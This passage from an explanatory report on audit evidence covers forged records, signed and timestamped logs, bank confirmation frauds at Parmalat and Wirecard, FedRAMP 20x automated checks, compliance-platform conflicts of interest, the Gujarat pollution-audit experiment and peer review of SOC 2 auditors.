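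PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer proved provenance, so honest photographers lost their proof too. Online tools still accepted the pictures because the standard procedure did not check for revoked certificates, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Cameras that had not reconnected to Nikon's service also continued to sign pictures. An auditor who relies on credentials should therefore find out whether the verification tool checks for revoked certificates.

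Even a camera without such a flaw can take a genuine photograph of a fake, such as an image on a screen. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA is not designed to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. A credential on a photograph of a replaced fire door would help establish which device took the photograph and when, but the auditor would still have to check whether the photograph shows the right door.

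### Backdating and false entry

A deadline combined with an outside record-keeper protects against backdating. Suppose the company has to enter each quarterly review in an independent, witnessed log within a week of the quarter's end. In November someone notices that the June review is missing. They can write and sign one, but they cannot insert it among July's entries without breaking the consistency proofs that the witnesses have already checked. If the company ran the log alone, it could reset the clock and rebuild the whole tree.

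The table compares three levels of protection for the June review, assuming the auditor rejects anything that misses the deadline of 7 July.

| What happened | Signature only | Signature and timestamp by 7 July | Entry in a witnessed log by 7 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrote the review in November and signed it again | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone first wrote the review in November | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
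| The company prepared two versions in June and showed the better one | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed if it logged both and the auditor reads all its entries |
| A thief signed a false review in June with a manager's key | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed if the manager monitors the log |
| The managers signed in June without doing the review | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The deadline's usefulness depends on when people forge records. In the earlier example, a company that skipped the review had a convincing record of it half the time, and an auditor who saw a record could put the odds that the review took place at 7.6 to 1. If four in five of those forgeries happen months later, when staff gather files for the audit, the deadline stops them and cuts the chance of a convincing record from 0.5 to 0.1. Companies that did the review will sometimes miss the deadline too.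 If that lowers their chance of having an acceptable record from 0.95 to 0.90, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, and the odds rise to 36 to 1.

That gain disappears if the forgery happens earlier. A compliance platform could have a language model draft a review for every control on the last day of each quarter and log it automatically, with valid signatures, timestamps and proofs. The chance of a convincing false record would return to 0.5, and the odds would be 7.2 to 1, slightly worse than with no deadline.

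Committing a record to the log early makes a false entry riskier, because the forger has to write it without knowing what will happen next. Someone who writes the June review in November can make it fit what has happened since. If a review written in June falsely states that a contractor's account is closed, and attackers get in through that account in September, the company cannot change the record. It then becomes evidence against the company, but only because something went wrong and somebody investigated.

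The auditor can also ask for commitments made closer to the event. For example, the database could send a hash of its change history to the outside log every night, before the compliance team has seen that history. A forger would then have to interfere with the database itself before that night's hash was sent.

### Keeping evidence valid for years

Audit evidence often has to outlast the technology that protects it. Certificates expire, and operators close their logs. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, January 2026) announced that a public certificate log would stop taking entries, move to two archives and then go offline. A company should therefore store each record with its inclusion proof and the witnessed root, so that an auditor can check it without the log. According to C2PA's security guidance, timestamps similarly let a tool validate a credential after the signer's certificate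 has expired.

A weakness in the signature algorithm is the harder problem. If someone discovers how to compute private keys from public ones, they can sign anything in anyone's name, including a timestamp dated years ago. Old signatures then prove little by themselves, because nobody can distinguish them from new forgeries.

The remedy is to timestamp the old evidence again, with a stronger algorithm, before forgery becomes possible. Suppose the June review has a token T₁ from an authority using algorithm A. The company later gets a second token from an authority using algorithm B:

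T₁ = Sign_A(H₁(review), 30 June 2026)
T₂ = Sign_B(H₂(review || T₁), 15 January 2027)

If someone breaks algorithm A in 2029, T₂ still shows that the review and T₁ both existed in January 2027. Nobody could forge T₁ then, so T₁ must be genuine, and the review dates from June 2026 at the latest. T₂ covers the review as well as T₁ because, if the old hash function H₁ also fails, a forger might find a different review that matches T₁. The company should also keep the certificate revocation lists of the time, to show that the first authority's key had not been revoked.

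Renewal adds little overhead because one token can cover many records. A company with 480 control records a year can put them in a Merkle tree and timestamp only the root. Connecting each record to the new token takes at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes.

This became a practical concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and said they do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half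 of 2027.

The statement named no algorithm and did not specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or hash functions. It also did not mention timestamps or stored evidence. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that US agencies had already issued two notices on 2 December that were hard to reconcile. Three agencies together saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

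An attack that Anthropic had published in July was much easier to assess. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model helped to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, without affecting any system in use. Anyone can confirm such an attack by running the code and watching it recover keys and sign messages, as the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out. A scheme designed for the post-quantum era can still turn out to be weak, as HAWK did, which is a reason to renew evidence under NIST's finished standards, and perhaps under two that use different mathematics.

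Evidence renewed before anyone could forge the old signatures is safe, but outsiders do not know when forgery became possible, or whether it has. Suppose someone had been able to forge an authority's signatures since October 2026. In November they could invent a June review, add a false token dated 30 June 2026, and obtain a genuine renewal of both in January 2027. The renewal would prove only that the false token existed in January.

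For an ordinary SOC 2 examination the immediate danger is small, because a company that wants to fake an access review has far easier methods than breaking a signature scheme, and both laboratories have restricted access to what they found. The risk is greater for records that people may dispute in ten years. Companies that hold such records have good reason to renew their timestamps under the new standards now, without waiting to learn which algorithms are weak. Auditors also have a safeguard in any root hash they copied into their working papers in July 2026. It does not depend on a signature, so it remains good evidence as long as the hash function remains secure and the auditor's file is intact.

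## Evidence obtained outside the audited party's control

Auditors can obtain evidence that the company did not write. They can ask a bank for a balance, query a database themselves or visit a factory unannounced. Language models do little to help a forger if the auditor is really dealing with the bank, the database or the factory. The auditors were not dealing with the bank at Parmalat or Wirecard, the two best-known failures of confirmation.

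### Parmalat and the company's own post

To confirm a bank balance, the auditor writes to the bank, which looks up the account and replies directly. Someone who wants to invent a balance then has to corrupt a bank employee or interfere with the correspondence between the auditor and the bank. Interfering with the correspondence is usually much easier.

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed at the end of 2002 that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. The SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of the regulator's fraud complaint, describes how Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation of an account that did not exist. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* cites testimony by Parmalat's former finance chief, Fausto Tonna, that the company picked the bank at random and faked the account with a scanner,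 a computer and a printer.

Parmalat's auditor, the Italian arm of Grant Thornton, seems to have relied on the company's internal mail to deliver its letters to the bank, according to the press article *Parma splat*. If so, anyone who controlled that mail could have discarded the letters and forged the bank's replies.

The Parmalat fraud collapsed once the auditor reached the real bank. In December 2003, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the account, and the bank replied with a three-line fax. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that the bank denied having a current account relationship with Bonlat and called the earlier confirmation false. The bank would presumably have given the same answer if asked a year earlier.

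Parmalat executives also testified that two senior partners at the Italian firm knew about the company's true finances and helped hide them. The partners denied fraud. If the executives were right, a better mailing procedure would not have helped, because the people running it did not want accurate replies.

### Wirecard and the trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large revenues from three partner companies that processed card payments on its behalf. Much of the money was supposedly held in escrow accounts managed by a trustee. After press accusations, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate the years 2016 to 2018.

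KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) found that about €1 billion of payments into those accounts had no support except the trustee's balance confirmations. KPMG received no statements from the bank that supposedly held the money. It was told this was because the trustee had ended the relationship and stopped answering Wirecard's inquiries. KPMG also saw no evidence that anyone had checked the trustee's reliability before appointing it.

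KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments, about 8% of the total, to bank statements. Even those statements came from Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned.

A special investigator for the German parliament later concluded that EY, Wirecard's auditor, appeared to have validated the revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. EY had also received some bank confirmations, but the NZ Herald quotes KPMG as saying it could not conclusively assess their reliability. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) listed the confirmations among the documents used to support the company's claim that the revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". Seven weeks later, Wirecard announced that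 €1.9 billion was missing, according to ESMA's *Fast track peer review report Wirecard*.

The supporting paperwork was also weak. KPMG received screenshots of transaction volumes and minutes of quarterly meetings with the partners. Wirecard had told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for 2016 and 2017, but EY supplied minutes for those years on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report. KPMG did not accuse anyone of fabricating the minutes, and Wirecard's earlier answer may have been a mistake.

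Another document request did produce forgeries. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that KPMG asked for the authorisation behind a €50 million payment, and that the head of accounting admitted forging documents connected with it. He denied any part in the wider fraud. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that a verdict on the former chief executive and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027.

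Parmalat's forgers had to control the post to fake a confirmation, but at Wirecard a dishonest trustee, or someone posing as one, would have been enough. An auditor therefore has to work out who actually holds the asset and find that party's address in a source the company did not supply. If a trustee says the money is at a bank, the auditor should confirm that directly with the bank.

### Electronic confirmation services

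Malloy, writing in the trade press, presents the online service Confirmation.com as a safer and faster answer to frauds like Parmalat's. The operator of such a service checks the identity of banks and audit firms when they join. The audited company authorises the request, the auditor sends it through the service, and the bank replies there. Nobody at the company handles the confirmation or chooses the return address, so a forged letterhead is useless.

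A forger can still bribe the bank employee who replies, or register a false bank with the service. The operator's identity check is important because hundreds of auditors may depend on it. The forger can also claim that a small trustee outside the network holds the money, in which case the auditor has to use email again.

Confirmation services establish who replied to the auditor, but not whether the reply is true. Wirecard's trustee could have joined one under its real name and confirmed the same false balance. A genuine reply also covers only the accounts the auditor asked about, and it won't show whether the company borrowed the money in an account for one night.

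Language models help forgers most when the auditor relies on email. In the alleged telecoms fraud, supposed customers wrote to lenders from imitation email domains. A model could keep up that correspondence for dozens of invented customers, each with its own tone and excuses for paying late. As a simple precaution, the auditor can call each customer on a number from a public register.

### The revision of ISA 505

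The IAASB (2026) discussed a first full draft of the revised ISA 505, its standard on confirmations, in September and plans to review a version for public consultation at its meeting on 7–10 December. If the board approves the draft, consultation opens in February 2027. The board is aiming for a final standard in the first quarter of 2028, and auditors will then need time to adopt it.

The project's stated aims are to deal with new technology and risks and to reinforce scepticism. Requiring auditors to establish independently that the respondent exists and is in a position to know would address both the Parmalat and Wirecard cases. The project also covers ISA 501 on inventory, which is relevant to observation because auditors attend stock counts under it.

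The AICPA has moved faster. According to a news report reposted by caalley, it announced a new US confirmation standard in May 2026, effective on 15 December 2028 with early adoption allowed. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* describes the proposal as covering information obtained from a knowledgeable external source. That presumably includes a balance the auditor reads directly on a bank's system.

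These standards are for financial audits. For other work, IAASB staff have been studying assurance on systems and controls, including controls at service companies, and are due to make recommendations in December.

### Querying the company's systems

Many compliance claims can't be confirmed by an outside party, such as a bank, because the only record is in the company's own systems. The auditor can ask for a read-only account on those systems, which can view data but not change it. To deceive the auditor, the company then has to falsify the system's contents, which is harder than editing an export.

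Access alone may not be enough if the auditor relies on a saved report that somebody at the company designed, because the report may, for example, filter out contractors. It is safer for the auditor to write the query, run it and keep the raw result. This requires technical staff and some set-up time. An audit firm with permanent access to 300 clients' databases would also be an attractive target for attackers, but access that expires after the test reduces that risk.

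A determined company could show the auditor a second database full of invented staff and logins. AI agents that write software have made this less far-fetched. If the service has public sign-up, the auditor can open an ordinary customer account and check that it appears in the database the company is showing. To pass this check, the company would have to copy real activity into the fake database as it happens.

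When the auditor reperforms a control, the result doesn't depend on the company's write-up of the original work, so a forger has to corrupt the inputs instead. But a clean result does not show that anyone performed the control at the time, because the company may have skipped it and happened to have no errors.

### Visits and counterparties

Observation works best for physical tasks. Staff who expect the auditor can perform a control they usually neglect, so an unannounced visit provides stronger evidence. If a factory skips a daily cleaning on one day in five, five visits on random days have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching at least one omission. These visits require travel and some wasted trips by the auditor, and they disrupt the company's work.

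The auditor can also compare the company's records with those of its customers or suppliers. Parmalat invented a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. The importer's records would have contained no such purchase. Tonna later admitted that the quantity would have given every Cuban 60 gallons of milk, so a plausibility check might have been enough to expose the fraud.

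| Procedure | What a forger has to corrupt | Main cost | A claim it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The third party, or the route to it | Chasing replies | That no other accounts or debts exist |
| Read-only access | The data in the live system | Setting up and securing the account | Whether a manager thought before clicking "approve" |
| Auditor's own extraction | The live data, since a filtered report no longer helps | Staff who can write queries | Events the system does not record |
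| Reperformance | The inputs to the control | Repeating the work | Whether the company did the work on time |
| Observation | Staff behaviour while the auditor watches | The auditor's time | What happens on other days |
| Unannounced visit | Staff behaviour on any day | Travel and disruption | Work done before the visits began |
| Matching a counterparty's records | The counterparty's records or honesty | Cooperation from a firm that owes the auditor nothing | Internal events with no counterparty |

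These procedures cannot easily show whether a board discussed a risk. Calendar entries and video-call logs can support the claim that directors met, but no outsider recorded what they discussed. The auditor can interview directors separately and ask who disagreed and what changed afterwards. Directors who never had the discussion would have to agree on a story and remember it, so interviews are better evidence than minutes, which Delve's clients could allegedly get ready-made. However, honest directors may also have forgotten the details. The auditor could ask to attend future meetings.

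### FedRAMP 20x

Confirmations and visits take people's time, so the US government is testing whether software can do more of the checking. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government agencies, has traditionally relied on long written descriptions of a provider's security. A newer version, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of this writing with automated checks of Key Security Indicators, the security capabilities a provider must demonstrate. Knox Systems, a vendor in this market, counts 56 indicators at the Low security level and 61 at Moderate (*FedRAMP news 2026*, 2026).

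A provider goes through three stages, which FedRAMP (2025) outlined for the first pilot:

1. It automates checks of the indicators. For example, a script might list every administrator and fail if any of them can log in with only a password.
2. An independent assessor examines and validates the approach.
3. The provider shows FedRAMP how the checks work. FedRAMP reviews the submission and decides whether to authorise the service.

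The first pilot ran from April to September 2025. According to FedRAMP, successful providers received a 12-month authorisation at the Low level without needing a federal agency sponsor. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions, 13 of which the programme finished reviewing during the pilot. FedRAMP says unexpected demand caused the backlog and a government shutdown made it worse.

The second pilot, at the Moderate level, ended in March 2026 with 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP authorised the first group on 6 March and six more providers by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the agency running the programme says the new process can take weeks, compared with months or years for the old one.

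FedRAMP's own reviews contain the most useful criticisms. Submissions in the first pilot ranged from "extremely high quality implementations" to "terribly confusing" ones, and no participant was interested in actively reusing an existing assessment such as a SOC 2 report. In the second pilot, assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test. This is a serious gap because their judgement is the main independent check.

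FedRAMP concluded that the first pilot had improved confidence and overall security. But its two reviews give figures for submissions and authorisations, not for the real security failures that the checks caught or missed. Compliance software was the largest category of submissions in the first pilot, which means many early participants were unusually good at presenting this kind of data. FedRAMP could learn more by planting known faults in volunteers' systems and counting how many the checks find.

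Machine-readable evidence is no harder to forge than prose if the provider runs the checks and sends the results. A forger can write "result: pass" in a file without inventing the convincing detail that false meeting minutes need. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when the assessor had examined the code behind the checks. Assessors should also run that code themselves, with their own read-only access and at times the provider does not know in advance. To fake a result, the provider would then have to tamper with the live system, as it would with any other query.

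### Where automated collection breaks

Commercial compliance platforms collect SOC 2 evidence in a similar way. An automated check can be accurate but still mislead. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives the example of a tool that confirms encryption on every database it monitors. If it monitors 37 of the company's 40 databases, its report of 100% encryption covers only those 37. The auditor needs a list of databases from another source, such as the cloud supplier's bill, which should include the unmonitored databases because the company pays for them too.

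Settings can change between checks. KPMG gives the example of branch protection, a rule that stops programmers from changing important code without approval. Someone can turn it off, make a change and turn it on again. If this happens for one random hour each month, a daily check at a random time has about a 40% chance of catching it at least once in a year. A check at the same time every night will never catch someone who knows the schedule. The log of changes to the setting would show all 12 occasions, if the same person cannot edit it.

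Some tests also prove much less than their titles suggest. KPMG warns against the "test of one", in which an auditor looks at a single security alert. The alert shows that the monitoring tool works, but not that staff dealt with alerts throughout the period.

A dashboard shows only what its operator has chosen to display, even though it looks like direct access. One public submission to the first pilot, described by FedRAMP (2025), includes a product that shows the provider's compliance status in real time to the provider, the assessor and the agency. This is convenient and makes a sudden change easier to notice, but if the provider controls the dashboard, a green light on it is still a statement by the provider. In financial audits, a bank feed that passes through the audited company's software has a similar weakness, which paragraph .10A of AS 1105 addresses.

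The platform's test may be wrong. KPMG says an auditor should treat a tool's data as a starting point. This matters more when the same faulty test is used for every client. The auditor can read the test's logic, then ask the company to create a harmless violation, such as a dummy administrator account protected only by a password. If the platform still reports a pass, the auditor should not rely on that test for any client.

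### The access review, three ways

Suppose the payroll-software company has 412 accounts on its main database in June, and six belong to people who no longer need access. The managers hurry through the list and remove only three of the six.

| | Supplied PDF | Auditor's live query | Reperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor does | Reads the signed review | Pulls the database's history of disabled accounts | Checks the 409 remaining accounts against outside staff records, and asks managers about a sample |
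| What a forger has to corrupt | One document | The history, unless the forger writes the review to fit it | The account list or the outside records |
| Would it expose a review that never happened? | Rarely | Often | Only if unneeded accounts remain |
| Would it find the three missed accounts? | No | No | People who have left, yes; people who changed jobs, only if sampled |

Staff records should come from an outside source, such as the audited company's health insurer, because the company may run its own payroll on its own software. The insurer's list will not include contractors, so the auditor has to check them separately.

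People who changed jobs are the hardest to find, because somebody has to judge whether they still need access. If all three missed accounts belong to such people, a random sample of 60 has a 38% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 90% would require a sample of 219, more than half the list. An auditor with limited time would do better to get a list of transfers between departments and check those people first.

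The live query has a different weakness. Administrators routinely disable accounts when people leave, whether or not anyone reviews the list. A forger who can read the database's history could pick three such accounts and fabricate a June review that supposedly found them. A language model connected to the system could do this in seconds, and the fabricated review would match the history.

Earlier, a matching history had a likelihood ratio of 19 because only 5% of companies that skipped the review would have one. If forgers work backwards from the history and that share rises to 40%, the ratio falls to about 2.4. The query then raises the odds that the review took place from 4:1 to 9.5:1, only slightly better than the 7.6:1 from a supplied PDF.

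Reperformance provides separate evidence. Suppose that unneeded accounts remain in 80% of quarters when a company skips the review and in 10% when it does one. If the auditor's check finds any that remain, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, in favor of the review having been done. If this result is roughly independent of the weakened query, the two together raise the odds that the review was done to about 43 to 1.

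The auditor can also make the query stricter by asking who disabled each account and why. If an automatic process closed all three on the days their owners left, the review did not find them. Suppose instead that a manager opened the full account list on 27 June, and the next day an administrator disabled three accounts belonging to people who had changed jobs weeks earlier. A review is then a much more likely explanation.

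## Who selects, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor who checks the June access review against staff records from an outside source has a good chance of exposing a fabrication. But these checks take time, and the company under examination usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so the auditor may lose the client if the result is bad. An auditor who is able to find fabricated evidence may therefore have reasons not to look for it.

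### Why nobody asks for a harder audit

Suppose the payroll-software company needs a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract. One firm offers to query the database and interview managers, which would take ten weeks and cost $20,000. Another offers to read the files on the compliance platform, which would take two weeks and cost $8,000. If the customer only checks that a report exists, the company gains nothing commercially by spending the extra $12,000, and the more thorough audit might reveal a failure that delays the contract.

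The customer could insist on a stricter audit, but would first have to read enough reports to tell the difference. A customer with 200 suppliers that spends two hours on each annual report needs 400 hours a year, and most of the benefit of catching a bad auditor goes to other customers. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, notes that many companies seek SOC 2 reports to satisfy contracts and argues that a savvy business partner will spot a cookie-cutter report. Spotting one is much easier with five reports side by side than with one alone.

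### How platforms refer clients to auditors

That article, published in February, was the first of the AICPA's 2026 warnings about "fast and easy" SOC work. It describes dozens of compliance platforms that dominate online searches for SOC 2 services. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of auditors, which are often small firms and sometimes have overseas operations. The client finds the platform, which then introduces the auditor or sells the examination as part of a package.

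An auditor that gets most of its clients from one platform has more reason to please the platform than any single client. Suppose an audit firm signs 300 reports a year at $8,000 each, and 240 of those clients come from one platform. The firm risks $8,000 a year if it displeases one client and $1.92 million if it displeases the platform. Delve's accusers allege a more concentrated arrangement, in which two firms handle nearly all of Delve's clients.

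In April the Journal of Accountancy followed up with *SOC engagements* (2026), on the ethics of these arrangements. It identifies two main threats: self-interest, where the auditor benefits financially from the platform, and undue influence, where the platform puts pressure on the auditor's judgement. Several of the contract terms it discusses would hinder a search for fabricated records. A platform that sets the examination fee or deadline can leave no time for tests outside its own software. If the auditor must pay the platform for access to evidence, every further request costs money. A non-disparagement clause could stop the auditor from telling a client that the platform's records are wrong. Some contracts let the platform sit in on discussions between the auditor and the client, which could discourage staff from admitting that a meeting never took place.

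The AICPA's code requires auditors to set their own fees, to apply safeguards to any significant threat or turn down the work, and to disclose referral fees to the client in writing. One weakness is that auditors assess these threats themselves. Another is that the disclosure goes to the client, who already knows about the platform, rather than to the customers who will rely on the report.

The critics quoted in February work for firms that lose business to cheap competitors. KPMG, which advises companies to ask how an auditor stays independent of a platform, loses business to them too. All of them have an interest in making cheap reports look bad, although that doesn't make them wrong. The platforms reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible, and an auditor who saves ten hours by using one can honestly charge less. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements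 and what CPAs should know* (2026), the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki says most companies hire credible firms.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm hires and pays the auditor comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The paper reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

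Since 1996, the rules had required these plants to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year and measure their pollution. The rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory, and many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

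The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
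4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced repeat checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit at 73% of plants, while the repeat checks found such readings at 19%. A reading just under the limit is convenient to invent because it passes without looking unusual.

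Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliant readings at a rate 29 percentage points higher than the repeat checks found. Under the reform, the gap was about 5 points. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the reform applied, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Pollution had also fallen, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, when the plants were surveyed about six months after the last audits. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The average reduction depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. The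 larger improvement among the dirtiest plants fits the way the regulator used penalties. It reserved closure warnings and power cuts mostly for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers tested the four parts only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit, very tentatively, at $7,300.

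### From factories to access reviews

In both the old Gujarat system and the market for SOC 2 reports, clients can shop for a lenient auditor, and a low price is a useful warning sign. At $150 an hour, a $3,000 fee pays for 20 hours, or 24 minutes for each of 50 controls.

The repeat checks are harder to copy. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can watch the June access review again in January, so a second auditor would need evidence that survives, such as the database's own history. Similarly, in AI compliance, a second examiner can rerun a test if the developer has kept that version of the model, but cannot rerun a meeting about the results. Paying auditors for accuracy would work only for questions with a definite answer. Two auditors should agree on how many former employees still have accounts, but they might honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment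 is adequate.

Auditors in Gujarat were inventing readings themselves. If a company deceives an honest auditor with fabricated records, better incentives for the auditor help only by making the auditor look harder. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant, whereas a bad SOC 2 report mainly costs a company sales, and only if customers read it.

The general result probably carries over: auditors report more truthfully when the client cannot replace them and somebody repeats their work. There is much less reason to expect the same 80% improvement, or any resulting improvement in companies' security. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. This applies to software companies too, since their systems are at least as complicated as those of a dye works.

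### Peer review

The main check on SOC 2 auditors is peer review, in which an accountant from another firm examines their work every three years. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), the reviewer reads a sample of the firm's files, weighted towards riskier work, and interviews staff. The sample must include SOC 1 and SOC 2 work if the firm does any. A firm can pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. The rating covers the firm's system for managing quality and gives no assurance about any single report. Audit firms normally choose and pay their own reviewers, so reviewers have the same conflict of interest as the auditors they review.

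In May, the AICPA warned peer reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers should ask about the firm's links with platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If the risk looks high, they may select about five engagements from different partners and check whether the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews on 1 June. Specialists also recheck some reviewers' work.

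Comparing five files works well against a firm that copies most of its reports. If half of them come from one template, the chance that a random five include at least two copies is 81%. If the firm copies one report in ten, the chance is 8%. A firm could also hide the copying by having a language model vary the risk assessments and test descriptions for each client. And because the reviewer mainly reads the auditor's file, both the audit and the review could miss a client's fabricated access review.

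A firm with deficient work may first have to revise its procedures or pay an outsider to review completed engagements. If it refuses to cooperate, the AICPA can remove it from the programme. According to the AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025), 82% of the reviews accepted from 2022 to 2024 for firms that do audits or similar work resulted in a pass, 12% in a pass with deficiencies and 6% in a fail. In 2024, reviewers judged 12% of the engagements they examined to be materially below standard. These figures cover all kinds of accounting work, so the rate for SOC 2 could be quite different.

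Only a state can take away an accountant's licence. In New York, removal from peer review counts as unprofessional conduct, according to a draft annual report in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026). In 2025 the state's committee monitored 132 firms with poor reviews or other problems and made 31 referrals for discipline. It keeps the review documents confidential unless they become evidence at a hearing.

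For several months, the AICPA's database for state regulators listed firms expelled from the programme only as "Not Enrolled", and the AICPA could not give the committee a complete list of firms. These gaps matter because peer review does not cover firms that never enrol. Pawlicki says accountants who sign fraudulent SOC reports without enrolling are breaking state law, but a state has to find them before it can enforce that law.

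In October the AICPA proposed changes to the criteria that SOC 2 auditors use to judge a company's controls, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Better criteria may make reports more useful, but they do not change who hires the auditor.

### Accreditation and public inspection

ISO certifiers and financial auditors face different kinds of checking.

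| | Peer review of SOC 2 auditors | Accreditation of ISO certifiers | PCAOB inspection of financial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Another accountant | A national or private accreditation body | A regulator's own staff |
| Who pays | The audit firm | The certifier | Mainly public companies and broker-dealers, through a levy |
| What they examine | A sample of files, every three years | Files, and some audits as they happen | Selected audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for others |
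| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, then action by the state | Loss of accreditation | Fines and a ban on auditing public companies |

Accreditation has one clear advantage over peer review because assessors watch certifiers at work. An assessor can see whether the auditor opens the database or just reads what the client has uploaded, although the auditor will probably be more careful with an assessor in the room. The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, also covers referral arrangements with consultancies, which platforms that write a client's policies closely resemble. It forbids certifiers to market their work as linked with a consultancy's, and requires them to act if a consultancy claims that certification would be easier or faster with them.

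Accreditation is voluntary in most markets, and an unaccredited certifier can issue a certificate that looks much like an accredited one. Accreditation bodies also depend on fees from the certifiers they assess. Where several accreditation bodies compete, as in the United States, a certifier can choose which one assesses it.

PCAOB inspectors have the best incentives of the three, since the audit firms neither choose nor pay them. The PCAOB publishes the flaws it finds in individual audits without naming the clients, and keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Inspectors found far fewer audits with insufficient evidence in 2025 than in 2024, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Audit & assurance*. The drop is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that inspection works, because inspectors choose different audits each year.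 They also work mainly from the auditor's files, so they too can miss a client's forgery.

### What a 5% repeat-audit rate would do

Suppose an audit firm charges $8,000 for a SOC 2 report. Doing the tests costs the firm $6,000 in staff time, and signing without doing them costs $500, so it saves $5,500 on each unsupported report. If the firm signs 200 unsupported reports a year and has just had its peer review, it can sign 600 in the three years before the next one and save $3.3 million.

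Now suppose an independent body repeats a random 5% of all SOC 2 examinations, and a repeat audit recognises an unsupported report 80% of the time. Each unsupported report then has a 4% chance of exposure (0.05 × 0.8). On average the firm signs 25 before the first exposure, saving

25 × $5,500 = $137,500

The firm's chance of going a whole year undetected is 0.96^200, or about 0.03%. If exposure closes a business worth more than $137,500 in future profit, signing unsupported reports is no longer profitable.

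The result depends on what the second auditor examines. If that auditor reads only the first auditor's file and recognises one unsupported report in ten, the chance of exposure falls to 0.5%. The firm then signs 200 reports on average before anyone notices, and saves $1.1 million. A repeat audit that takes six months lets the firm sign another 100 reports and save another $550,000.

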